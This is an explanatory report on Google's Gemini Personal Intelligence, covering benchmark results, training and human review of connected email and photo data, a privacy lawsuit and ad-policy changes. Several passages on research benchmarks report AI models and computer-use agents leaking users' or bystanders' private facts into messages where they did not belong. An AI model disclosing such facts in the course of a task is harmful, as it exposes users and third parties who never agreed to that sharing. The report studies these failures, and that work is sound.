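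*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that even leading models struggled with the long histories and shifting preferences in the first version of the benchmark. The new version has more than 1,000 invented people and 26,000 preferences, and it focuses on preferences that people reveal without stating them. This is closer to Gemini's task with an inbox, where few people write down what they like. However, *StreamProfileBench* (2026) notes that neither version uses material from real users. Real people are probably less consistent than invented ones. They also share accounts and buy presents, so a brother's heavy metal tickets can be mistaken for evidence of the user's own taste.

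Zhou and colleagues studied seven real volunteers, who checked the questions about their own preferences. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.0% on tracking how those preferences had changed and 81.7% on explaining why someone's behavior had changed.

It did worst at predicting choices. The researchers had it rank several options for a new situation and compared its ranking with the volunteer's own. It scored 59.2 out of 100. A random order would score about 50 if the researchers converted the usual measure of agreement, which runs from −1 to 1, in the simplest way.

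Reading more of a person's history did not help much with these rankings. All the models and memory systems in the main comparison scored between 56.8 and 59.2, whether they read the whole history or about 1% of it. Gemini scored slightly higher, at 61.4, when it saw the photos with their dates and places but not the conversations about them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the conversations contain conflicting signals, while the photos show a person's broad, stable habits.

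Google promotes Personal Intelligence largely for recommendations, so this result matters more to its users than the score on facts. Johnson and Gabe liked their suggestions, which is compatible with this result because a list of five books can please a reader without matching the order in which they would have chosen them. The benchmark is a harder test, and seven people are too few to show how well Gemini predicts users' choices in general.

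### Personal facts in the wrong place

Several research groups have tested for the fault that Caswell complained about. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that each came with about ten short facts about the user. In 200 cases, facts from one part of the user's life were irrelevant to a question about another. In 100 others, the model needed at least one of the facts to answer well.

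| Model | Failed by using irrelevant facts | Failed to make full use of relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 16.5% |

The two Gemini models were very good at using personal facts but poor at leaving them out when they were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well at both, so a model can use personal facts and still stay on the subject.

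These percentages are much higher than a user should expect in daily life. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of facts and questions that led models to make mistakes. When they randomly shuffled the facts among the cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their earlier level. They also asked each of the 200 questions three times and counted a failure if any reply was bad. Gemini 3 Pro's 59.5% failure rate could therefore mean that as few as 20% of its replies were bad.

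Another 200 cases tested whether a user's stored beliefs would sway answers that should have been neutral. Gemini 3 Pro failed all of them, and the median failure rate was about 98%. This kind of over-personalization is harder to spot than an unwanted mention of a book fair, because the user already agrees with the answer.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without a memory of the user, on 1,700 test items. Adding a memory system lowered the scores by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory and between 25.7 and 69.0 with it, depending on the memory system.

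Hu and colleagues found two causes. The memory systems nearly always returned something, even when nothing in the store was relevant. Any search that ranks items by similarity has this weakness, since one item always comes first, however poor the match. The models then gave the retrieved facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. ("Attention" here means the weights a model calculates for the different parts of its input.)

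A stricter search can keep out irrelevant personal facts, but it can also exclude facts the model needs. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only facts whose similarity to the question was above a set level. At the strictest setting, the average failure rate for irrelevant facts fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed 97% of the questions that needed a personal fact, up from 20%. Having a second model choose the facts worked better. It reduced failures with irrelevant facts from 50% to 31%, while failures with useful ones rose from 19% to 27%.

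Similarity is a poor guide because a fact can be on the right subject and still be unsuitable for the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. A search will find the preference because it is about music, but music with a strong rhythm is a poor choice for someone trying to sleep.

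To fix this, Feng and colleagues have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if the preference mattered. They report that this fixed nearly 80% of the bad answers they had collected from a large commercial assistant. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They grouped the facts by area of life before the model read them, which reduced the use of irrelevant facts by 8.8% on average across seven models.

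None of these groups tested Personal Intelligence itself. They mostly gave models short facts from past conversations, whereas Google's system also searches a person's apps, and Google can train and instruct its models for that task. The Gemini app has since moved to Gemini 4 models, which may be better at leaving facts out. The benchmark figures are therefore not error rates for the product, though Google's own list and Caswell's recipe show that it has had the same fault.

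### Whether users can catch the errors

Google leaves much of the correcting to users. They can check the sources Gemini gives, correct it, or have it answer again without personal data. Woodward also asks them to give bad answers a "thumbs down". These steps all depend on the user noticing a mistake.

Feng and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether one of a user's preferences was relevant to a request. When it wasn't, the volunteers recognized this 86% of the time. Four AI models, none of them Google's, did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%.

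A Gemini user sees the finished answer but not the preference that shaped it. Caswell, who tests AI products for a living, writes that she did not realize how bad her answers were until she compared them with those from her work account, which doesn't have the feature. She could at least see the book fair in her recipe, but someone who asks about socks and is told only about running socks may just think the answer is short.

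Source references help most when Gemini has misread a record. A user who sees that a concert suggestion came from a ticket receipt will remember that the tickets were for their brother. References help much less when the search has missed something. A summary of last month can leave out fourteen of twenty activities and still link correctly to a genuine email for each of the other six. The investor's list of founders could have been incomplete in the same way without the investor knowing.

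Corrections work best for clear, lasting facts, such as "I don't like golf". They work less well for habits with exceptions, and Venkatachary says that Gemini is more likely to overlook ambiguous corrections. For example, "I don't usually eat steak" doesn't make clear whether Gemini should ever suggest a steakhouse. Each correction also addresses only one conclusion, so a parent who has ruled out golf may still get suggestions about swimming because the same photo library includes pictures of swimming lessons.

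Answering again without personal data is the best of these remedies for over-personalization, because it lets the user make the comparison that Caswell made by accident. It can't help with looking up a flight, because without access to Gmail, Gemini can't know which airline the user booked. The only reliable check is still the airline's email. Opening it takes some of the time that Gemini was supposed to save, though much less than searching for it if Gemini provides a link.

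Users can report a bad answer to Google with a "thumbs down", but this does not correct the answer. People report only the mistakes they notice, so the reports are a skewed sample. Google will hear about mistakes like the closed shop and the book fair more often than about an email that Gemini never found.

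## What does Google keep, read and train on?

Google does not put a user's whole inbox or photo library into its training data, but it can train its models on the parts that Gemini uses to answer a question. Google saves those parts with the chat, and human reviewers read some of the chats. If an email is short, Google can save all of it, show it to reviewers and train on it.

### What Google said at launch and what its help pages add

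In the launch post, Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google trained on "limited info", such as prompts and the model's responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal details. In his tire-shop example, Gemini used the road-trip photos, the picture of the license plate and the emails about the van only to produce its replies. Google wanted its models to learn to find a plate number when asked, without learning the number itself.

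Google's help page says it also trains on the summaries, excerpts, generated media and inferences that Gemini draws from a person's emails, files and photos while answering, and on information about how the model reached its answer. For example, Gemini might infer that a family drives to Oklahoma every summer, which reveals more about them than any one photo does. If an email is brief or especially relevant, Google adds, "the summary may just be the email or file".

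These accounts are compatible only because of the word "directly". If Gemini quotes an email in its response, training on responses means training on some of that email. Woodward's post linked to the January paper, where Venkatachary had already listed summaries, excerpts and inferences. Google therefore disclosed most of the longer list from the start, though not where most people would read it. Even Bitdefender, a security company, took the promise to be broader than it was. Its *Google’s AI Search can now read your Gmail and Photos* credited Google with not using the content to train new models, though it also warned that emails and photos are among the most sensitive data a person has, and that personalized inference can subtly shape search results.

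Google makes a stronger promise about the Gemini features inside Gmail, which do not use a person's content to train generative AI models, according to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. But the same page warns that Workspace data shared with the Gemini app or Search services for Personal Intelligence may be used for training. So asking about an email in the Gemini app may add it to the training data, even though asking the same question inside Gmail would not. Google makes a similar promise for Google Photos, with a similar exception for other services.

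This distinction has also caused confusion. In November 2025 the security company Malwarebytes warned that Google might be training AI on Gmail, then withdrew the warning after reading Google's documentation more closely, as California Insider's *Google Denies Claims That It’s Reading Gmails to Train Its AI* reported. Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, has also said that personal Gmail data does not train Google's AI, according to eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail*. The withdrawal and Barnes's assurance are right about Gmail's own features, but not about excerpts that the Gemini app takes from Gmail after a user connects it.

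### One email's route through the system

Suppose a user's neighbor, Priya, writes, "The spare key is under the blue pot. The alarm code is 4471. I'm back Sunday." On Saturday, the user asks the Gemini app how to get into Priya's house.

| Step | What happens to the email | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Gmail keeps it | Deleting the email |
| Retrieval | Google's software finds it and passes it to Gemini | Leaving Workspace disconnected, or turning personalization off for that chat |
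| Excerpt | Gemini gives the key's hiding place and the code in its answer, which is most of the email | The same two controls |
| Saving | Google stores the chat in the user's Gemini activity | Turning off Keep Activity, which also cuts Gemini off from Gmail |
| Cleaning | Google reduces the personal information or applies a technique such as differential privacy | No user setting; Google may skip this step when it deals with abuse or harm |
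| Training | Google may train models on the question, the excerpt and the answer | Turning off Keep Activity, or using the separate training control where it has arrived |
| Human review | A reviewer may read the chat | Turning off Keep Activity, except for safety reviews and feedback |

Until November 2026, a user could not get the answer without also allowing training, because both depended on Keep Activity. The new training control separates them, but Google describes it as covering future activity.

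Deleting the chat also keeps it out of future training, unless a reviewer has already seen it. Google does not say how soon it selects chats, so a user can't tell how quickly they need to delete one. According to Google's October privacy notice, no Gemini setting stops Google from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

Google saves questions asked in AI Mode in Search Services History, which can include data from connected apps, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. Turning that history off keeps later activity out of AI training unless the user sends feedback. Euronews (2026) reported in July that Google had explicitly excluded Google Photos from the new history policy. But someone who connects Photos to Search still permits Google to train on summaries and inferences drawn from the library.

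Training matters because a language model can memorize rare text. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Google also lets anyone download some of its models, including Gemma 4. In the training-data summary for Gemma 4, Google gives chats with Gemini Apps as an example of the user data it uses, but doesn't specify whether those chats included excerpts from connected apps. If a downloadable model memorized Priya's alarm code, Google could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

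### What human reviewers see

Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better answers for Google's models to learn from. Some work for outside companies that Google calls service providers. Google says they review "a subset" of the data but doesn't say how large it is.

When a chat uses Gmail, a reviewer may see the question, the answer and the excerpts the answer drew on, including the full text of a short email. Reviewers can read summaries and inferences based on a person's photo library, but they see the photos themselves only after the user sends feedback or when Google is dealing with abuse or harm. Google says it will ask permission before sharing images and recordings saved in Search Services History with outside reviewers to improve its models.

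When a user submits feedback on an answer, reviewers may also look at "some of your Gmail inbox or Photos library media", according to Google. A "thumbs down" counts as feedback, so someone who gives one because Gemini got an alarm code wrong may be letting a stranger read the original email and others around it. Correcting Gemini in the chat is safer when the subject is private, but the correction won't reach the people who could fix the fault.

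If a user sends feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google still collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps.

### What the safeguards can guarantee

Google encrypts personal data in storage and as it moves between the company's systems, according to Venkatachary. This protects the data from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but it does not limit what Google does with the data, since Google's software has to decrypt an email before Gemini can use it.

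As another safeguard, Google removes the link between a chat and the user's Google Account before outside reviewers see it, but the text may still reveal who the user is. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. The New York Times soon identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from the surnames and places she had searched for. An excerpt from an email can be more revealing than a search, because emails often begin with the recipient's name and end with the sender's.

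Separating chats from accounts also has a drawback for users, because Google gives it as the reason for keeping reviewed chats after someone deletes their activity. Google promises this separation specifically for service providers, and the notice does not make clear whether Google's own staff also see chats without the account attached.

Google also tries to reduce the personal information in the text. For Search, it describes filters that automatically remove "a broad range" of identifying or sensitive details. A filter can recognize a phone number fairly easily. In Priya's email, it might remove her name and perhaps the code, though four digits could also be a year or a price. It might miss "under the blue pot", which doesn't look personal but is the detail most useful to a burglar. Google publishes no figure for how much its filters miss. If they caught 99% of such details, and a million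 saved answers contained one each, 10,000 details would remain.

Google gives numbers only for location. Before Google stores the location attached to a chat, it replaces the location with an area of more than three square kilometers that has at least 1,000 users. But if Gemini's answer mentions the user's city or hotel, the mention stays in the text.

### Differential privacy

Unlike the other safeguards, differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Introduced by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006, it adds enough randomness to a calculation that the result would be almost as likely with or without any one person's data. Someone who sees the result then can't learn much about whether that person's data was included or what it contained.

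A survey on an embarrassing subject shows how this works. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes then say yes 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no say it 25% of the time. A single "yes" proves little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 450 out of 1,000 people say yes, that share is about (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 40%.

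In general, a randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. In the survey, the two probabilities of a "yes" differ by a factor of 75/25 = 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. When a company trains a language model this way, M is the training process and the result is the finished model. Engineers usually limit how far any one example can change the model at each step, then add random noise. They also tend to use a slightly looser guarantee, which adds a very small probability to the right-hand side.

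The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose a model trained without Priya's email had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the email's text in reply to a certain prompt. Training on the email could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million if ε = 1, or about 22,000 in a million (2.2%) if ε = 10. Both models would be differentially private, and Google's help pages do not give a value for ε.

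The pages also don't define what counts as one person's data. If Google protected each chat separately with ε = 1, and the alarm code appeared in ten chats, the combined limit would be e^10, the same as for ε = 10.

Priya's email might not get this protection. Google says it reduces personal information "or" applies techniques like differential privacy, so it may filter a chat without applying differential privacy. For AI Mode, Google mentions only reducing personal information. Differential privacy in training also doesn't hide anything from a reviewer, who reads the chat itself.

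### What remains after an app is disconnected

Disconnecting Gmail stops Gemini from searching it but doesn't delete the excerpts already saved in old chats. Suppose the user asked about the key on 1 March 2026 and disconnected Workspace in April. With the default 18-month limit, the chat stays in their Gemini activity until 1 September 2027, and Google can use it for training until then. Reviewed chats have a three-year limit. If that limit runs from the review, and a reviewer reads the chat in late August 2027, a copy could last until late August 2030.

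The user can end this sooner by deleting the chat, which is one step in the longer procedure for removing a fact from Gemini. They can also shorten the automatic deletion period from 18 months to three months. The connected apps will still work and reviewers will have less time to select the chat, but the user will lose their older conversations.

Google keeps Search data used to train its AI models for longer, up to four years, and separates it from the user's account. Turning off Search Services History does not delete activity already saved, and Google can continue to use it. Google can also keep an image or recording already selected for training for the full four years, even if the user deletes the original activity.

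None of these periods applies to what a model has already learned. Deleting a chat does not change a model that Google trained on it. To remove the chat's influence reliably, Google would normally have to retrain the model without it.

### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

The main court case about Gemini and Gmail, *Thele v. Google*, began two months before Personal Intelligence launched and concerns the Gemini features inside Gmail, Chat and Meet. In this proposed class action in California, two users alleged that Google had once asked people to opt in to Gemini in those services and then turned it on by default. They claimed Google used it to "access and exploit the entire recorded history of its users' private communications", including every email and attachment (Insurance Journal, 2025). They relied partly on a 1967 California law against secretly recording confidential communications.

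Google denied wrongdoing. On 21 January 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the users did not allege that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*).

Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint on 7 July and gave the users 21 days to file a new one. To sue in a US federal court, a person must show a concrete injury, and these users had claimed only that Gemini "could be used" to track their data. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quoted her finding that they had not observed Gemini using their data, for example in targeted ads or personalized suggestions. She also found no basis for an order against Google, since the users could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. Wen, a litigation lawyer, concluded that plaintiffs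 must plausibly allege what an AI tool did with their data, not only what it could do. The ruling did not decide whether Google's conduct was lawful.

MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the users had filed an amended complaint, which again accused Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in. No ruling on it had been reported by early December.

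People who use Personal Intelligence would find it easier to show that Gemini had used their data, because it often names the email behind an answer. But they switched the feature on, so Google could argue that they consented. A case about training would probably depend on what they had agreed to, and whether Google, by promising not to train "directly" on the inbox, had told them that it might train on an excerpt as long as the email itself.

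## What can it infer about private matters and about other people?

Personal Intelligence can infer things that no single email, photo or search contains, including things about a user's health. It can also infer things about relatives and friends, who may not know that their information is in the user's account. Google says Gemini tries not to bring up sensitive subjects unprompted. Google has not published a test of that rule, and researchers have found that similar systems often reveal private facts in the wrong setting.

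### What Google says it derives

Google says it uses connected data to create "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". It uses Google Photos to infer a user's interests, their relationships to the people in the pictures, and the places they have visited, which it works out by matching the user's face to the times and locations of photos.

Photos taken at the same address every Sunday morning for two years suggest a church, a parent's home or a new partner, while a single photo shows only that the user was there once. Google warns that the shared data may relate to "race, religion, and health", though it does not say that it sets out to infer anyone's religion.

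### The guardrail on sensitive subjects

Woodward and Venkatachary both say, in nearly the same words, that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as the user's health, but will discuss that data if the user asks. Neither lists the other subjects that count as sensitive.

Suppose a user's Gmail contains a pharmacy receipt for folic acid, their calendar has an entry for "Dr. Lindqvist, 8:15", and they recently searched for an easy-grip jar opener. None of these items names an illness, but together they point to rheumatoid arthritis. A web search shows that Dr. Lindqvist is a rheumatologist, a specialist in joint disease. Rheumatologists often prescribe folic acid to reduce the side effects of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, and arthritis can make jars hard to open. The receipt alone might suggest a planned pregnancy, because doctors recommend folic acid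 to people who hope to conceive.

Bayes' rule shows how weak clues add up:

odds after the clues = odds before × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × strength of clue 3

The strength of a clue is how many times more likely it is to appear if the person has the condition than if they don't. The table uses invented strengths of 5 for the receipt, 30 for the appointment and 4 for the search. It assumes that 1 in 100 people has the condition, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. It also assumes that the clues are unrelated except through the condition.

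| Clues | Odds | Probability of arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt only | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Appointment only | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| Search only | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| All three | 600 to 99 | 86% |

Gemini can reach the same conclusion without doing this calculation. The conclusion would still be wrong for about one in seven people with these clues.

How much the guardrail helps depends on what the user asks for.

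| Request | What the guardrail seems to require |
|---|---|
| "What should I cook tonight?" | Gemini should not mention arthritis |
| "What do my records suggest about my health?" | Gemini may discuss it |
| "Recommend a keyboard" | Unclear: Gemini could suggest one for stiff hands without giving the reason, and so act on the assumption without stating it |
| "Tell my manager I'll be late on Tuesday" | Unclear: the appointment is a recorded fact, so naming the doctor involves no assumption |

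Letting Gemini discuss such matters when asked is sensible, since a user may need a list of their medicines for a new doctor. But anyone who picks up the user's unlocked phone can ask too. The guardrail also applies only to what Gemini brings up, not to what Google's software retrieves. If Gemini uses the receipt in an answer, a human reviewer may later read the excerpt.

### How well models infer private facts

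Photos alone reveal a lot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, asked 251 volunteers for ten photos each and for accurate information on 12 personal attributes, including age, income, occupation and health. Their system uses one model to describe the photos individually and in groups of three, and another to combine the clues and generate follow-up questions.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system scored 90.5 out of 100, compared with 75.5 for 50 people who were allowed to use search engines. On the health questions, it scored 89.8 and the people scored 78.9. It took about three and a half minutes per person, while the human judges took eleven and a half. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, the system scored 88.1.

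These scores give partial credit for near misses, and the health questions covered hygiene, daily routine and general health, not diagnoses. The volunteers also chose photos that subtly reflected the attributes, which made the task easier than with ten random pictures. But a real photo library has thousands. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Pro the photos with a single prompt, its score rose from 58.7 with five photos to 78.6 with ten, then barely changed with an eleventh.

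*MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that read images and text, and suggests that the privacy risk comes more from reasoning that combines clues than from perception. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini inferred personal attributes just from the advertisements people saw, and did better than guesses based on Australian census data for nearly every attribute.

### People who never opted in

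Suppose the user's sister, Ana, emails to say that she has left her husband and is staying with a friend. The user has connected Gmail, so Gemini can read the message. Ana did not agree to this and may not know about it. She cannot disconnect the app, inspect the memory summary or correct a mistake in it, because those controls are in the user's account. Her face may also be in the user's photos, and her address and birthday in their contacts.

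Researchers call this interdependent privacy, because Ana's privacy depends on her sibling's choices. It has received little attention in work on AI assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that affected other people. Of the 123 roles it recorded for those people, only eight were like Ana's, in which someone's information reaches the assistant through a user's data.

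In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to judge such cases, which she called contextual integrity. On this view, sharing a fact is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone originally shared it, so a fact is not simply private or public. To judge that, we consider who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shared it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who properly tells the human resources department about a medical appointment. If a colleague asks whether the employee is free for a meeting at that time, an assistant should say only that the time is taken.

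Ana emailed her sibling, a Gemini user, in confidence about her separation from her husband. If Gemini uses the email to remind the sibling to call her, it arguably keeps that confidence. If it drafts a party invitation to the whole family and leaves out her husband's name, it may reveal the separation to relatives she hasn't told.

To respect these norms, an assistant first has to recognize whom the information affects. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight models with 97 invented scenarios, involving things like group photos, contact lists and shared chats. Six models scored above 90% on recognizing that the information belonged to several people. But seven scored below 74% on identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% on judging whether sharing was appropriate. Sharing was wrong in every scenario, so a model that always objected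 would have scored 100% on that last question. The models tested were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are much older than the Gemini 4 models.

An assistant can also get other people wrong by assuming they share the user's traits. In the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, models failed 45.1% of the cases that could lead them to apply a user's attributes to someone in a similar situation. For example, a user with arthritis who asks for gift ideas for Ana might get a list of easy-grip kitchen tools.

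Contextual integrity does not settle every case, because people disagree about the norms. Gupta and colleagues had people check their judgments of which facts were appropriate to use, and the reviewers agreed 86.5% of the time, so even an assistant that followed those judgments perfectly would sometimes upset someone.

### Facts in the wrong setting

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied tasks like writing the message to the manager in the arthritis example. They invented ten people, each with about 147 personal facts on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. They gave models all the facts about a person and asked for a message to someone, such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 judged which facts belonged in each message from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the unanimous verdicts.

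| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they did not belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column covers about 46 tasks per person, with five attempts at each, so it does not show the chance of a leak in a single message. GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only with the repeated attempts. For an average profile, 9.6% is about 14 facts, so the 40 messages contained at least 14 improper disclosures. A person who uses an assistant for years would send far more than 40 messages.

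Some leaks were serious. One message to a landlord mentioned that the user's nursing license had been suspended, and one to a university's financial aid office gave the date of a change in blood-pressure medication. More often, the messages covered the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, along with 14.3% of those it should not have had. Stricter privacy instructions reduced the leaks, but the messages left out more necessary facts.

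Mireshghallah and colleagues gave the model every fact, whereas Google's software selects a few. Selection should help, but the selected facts can still reveal something together that none reveals alone. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 invented cases. In one, a user's past conversations show only when combined that the user is repaying overdue rent at a particular community center on a particular date. The user then asks for a routine message about changing a payment date.

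Yang and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, records chosen by six memory systems and told it not to volunteer private facts. It still revealed the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the full history and zero when it had no history. They counted a case only if at least two of three attempts revealed the secret.

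The same experiment suggests that checking a draft before release may work better than a privacy instruction. With one memory system, a stronger instruction reduced disclosures only from 13.9% to 13.2%, while a second model that checked each draft eliminated them. With another system, the instruction reduced them from 11.1% to 5.9% and the checker to 0.3%. Google has not said whether its guardrail is an instruction, a separate check or part of Gemini's training. Training can also increase disclosures. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model tuned to be more helpful could start volunteering irrelevant private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

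### Is this any different from searching your own inbox?

One defense of Personal Intelligence is that the user already has the data. This argument works well for lookups, because when Gemini finds the user's own hotel booking, nobody learns anything they were not meant to know.

Many users also seem to accept inferences about themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. They were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were generally comfortable with the AI company using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. The study did not include people like Ana, who told her sibling one fact and did not agree to whatever software might infer from it.

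Another defense, that a keyword search could find the same things, is only partly true. The user could find Ana's email by typing her name, but could not find the arthritis that way, because the word appears in none of the three items. Yang and colleagues tested how much the links between records matter by replacing shared names and identifiers so the records no longer matched. Although the service, place and date in each secret stayed visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another.

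A patient person could make many of these connections by hand, as Liu and colleagues' human judges did, so part of the change is that they now take less effort. *Position* (2025) warns that language models make it easy for malicious users to gather sensitive facts about bystanders. For example, someone with years of an ex-partner's emails and photos could ask where that person probably lives now. Google's published guardrail gives the user's own health as its example and does not mention other people's private lives.

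Gemini's answers normally go only to the account holder. This protects privacy well when the user asks a private question on their own phone. It works less well in a car, where Android Auto may read the answer aloud to passengers, and even less well when the assistant writes to other people. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 AI agents that operate a computer for their user. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9% of scenarios, and those best at completing tasks were sometimes among the worst for leaks. The scenarios were designed as stress tests, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. Google designed its own agent to ask before it sends an email, but this prevents a leak only if the user reads the draft closely enough to notice the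 extra detail.

Gemini could reveal a person's secret to the account holder without sending anything to anyone else. Suppose Ana is pregnant and has not told her family. Her sibling asks Gemini to choose a wine for her, and it suggests something without alcohol because it has inferred from recent photos and messages in the sibling's account that she is pregnant.

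## Can Google use the connected data to target advertising?

Google can use the data to target ads if the user has connected it to Google Search. Since 16 October 2026, Google's privacy policy has allowed it to personalize ads with information that Search takes from a person's Gmail, Drive or Google Photos. Google says it does not base ads directly on the inbox or photo library. For now, the policy does not seem to allow this use of data that a person connects only to the Gemini app.

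### The promise Google made in 2017

Google used to scan the messages in free Gmail accounts to choose ads. In 2014 it stated in its terms of service that its "automated systems analyze your content (including e-mails)" for purposes including "tailored advertising", The Christian Science Monitor's *Privacy concerns* reported. The practice led to lawsuits, including some from people without Gmail accounts who objected to Google scanning their emails to Gmail users.

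In June 2017 Google promised that the content of consumer inboxes would no longer "be used or scanned for any ads personalization", according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Gmail still showed ads, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity.

The promise covered only advertising. A Google spokesperson told NBC that the company might still analyze email to customize search results. Google was also slow to change its privacy policy. Pixel Envy noted in *Despite Announcing Otherwise, Google's Revised Privacy Policy Still Permits It to Mine* that a version revised after the announcement still allowed the old practice. In May 2021, Google repeated that it never used content from Gmail, Photos or Drive for ads. It eventually added a sentence to its privacy policy ruling out "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos".

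That sentence was still in force when Personal Intelligence reached AI Mode in January 2026. PhoneArena's *Google Search's AI Mode just got a new superpower* reported that Google promised not to use people's data to show them ads, though it did not quote Google. In March, Google said AI Mode would stay free of ads "for now" for people who had connected their apps, but that it expected to show them ads later, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). That spring, the policy still ruled out ads based on people's email.

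### What changed in the policy

The current version of Google's *Privacy Policy* took effect on 16 October. The table compares it with the previous version, using the side-by-side passages in *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) and on anoni.net.

| Subject | Before 16 October 2026 | Since 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads based on Drive, Gmail or Photos | None | None, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to another Google service with personalized ads |
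| What Search may do with data the user lets it read | No such passage | Process some of it to "personalize content, including ads" |
| What Google bases ads on | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

Unlike the old promise, which had no conditions, the new one depends on whether a user connects an app, and a user can make that choice without thinking about ads.

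The exception also applies to services "that support personalized ads" rather than to specific named products. If Google began showing personalized ads in the Gemini app, the exception could cover that app without Google changing the wording.

Google can now base an ad on an AI Mode answer that draws on a person's email, because such an answer is "personalized content" (last row of the table).

Both versions of the sentence name only Drive, Gmail and Photos. AI Mode can now read Calendar too, and Google is adding Wallet. The sentence may never have covered either one, though Google could have separate rules for financial data.

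### Does the exception cover the Gemini app?

The change got little attention until 23 October, when Sood (2026) reported it in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*. Later reports disagreed about its scope. Sattelberg (2026) made the broadest claim in the headline *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data if Personal Intelligence is enabled*. Ghedin wrote that anything shared with Gemini or AI Mode became "fair game" for ads. But Mehrotra (2026) wrote in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* that the exception covered only data connected to AI search, and Shah wrote that Google does not use data from the Gemini app for ads.

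Google's wording supports the narrower reading. In the new passage, Google says that users may let Search or Gemini Apps access their data, and that Search may use some of that data for ads. It does not say that Gemini Apps may do the same.

Google says on its help page about connecting apps to Search that Search may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from a person's email and photos. It adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". An early version of Google's page had answers about AI training and human reviewers but none about ads.

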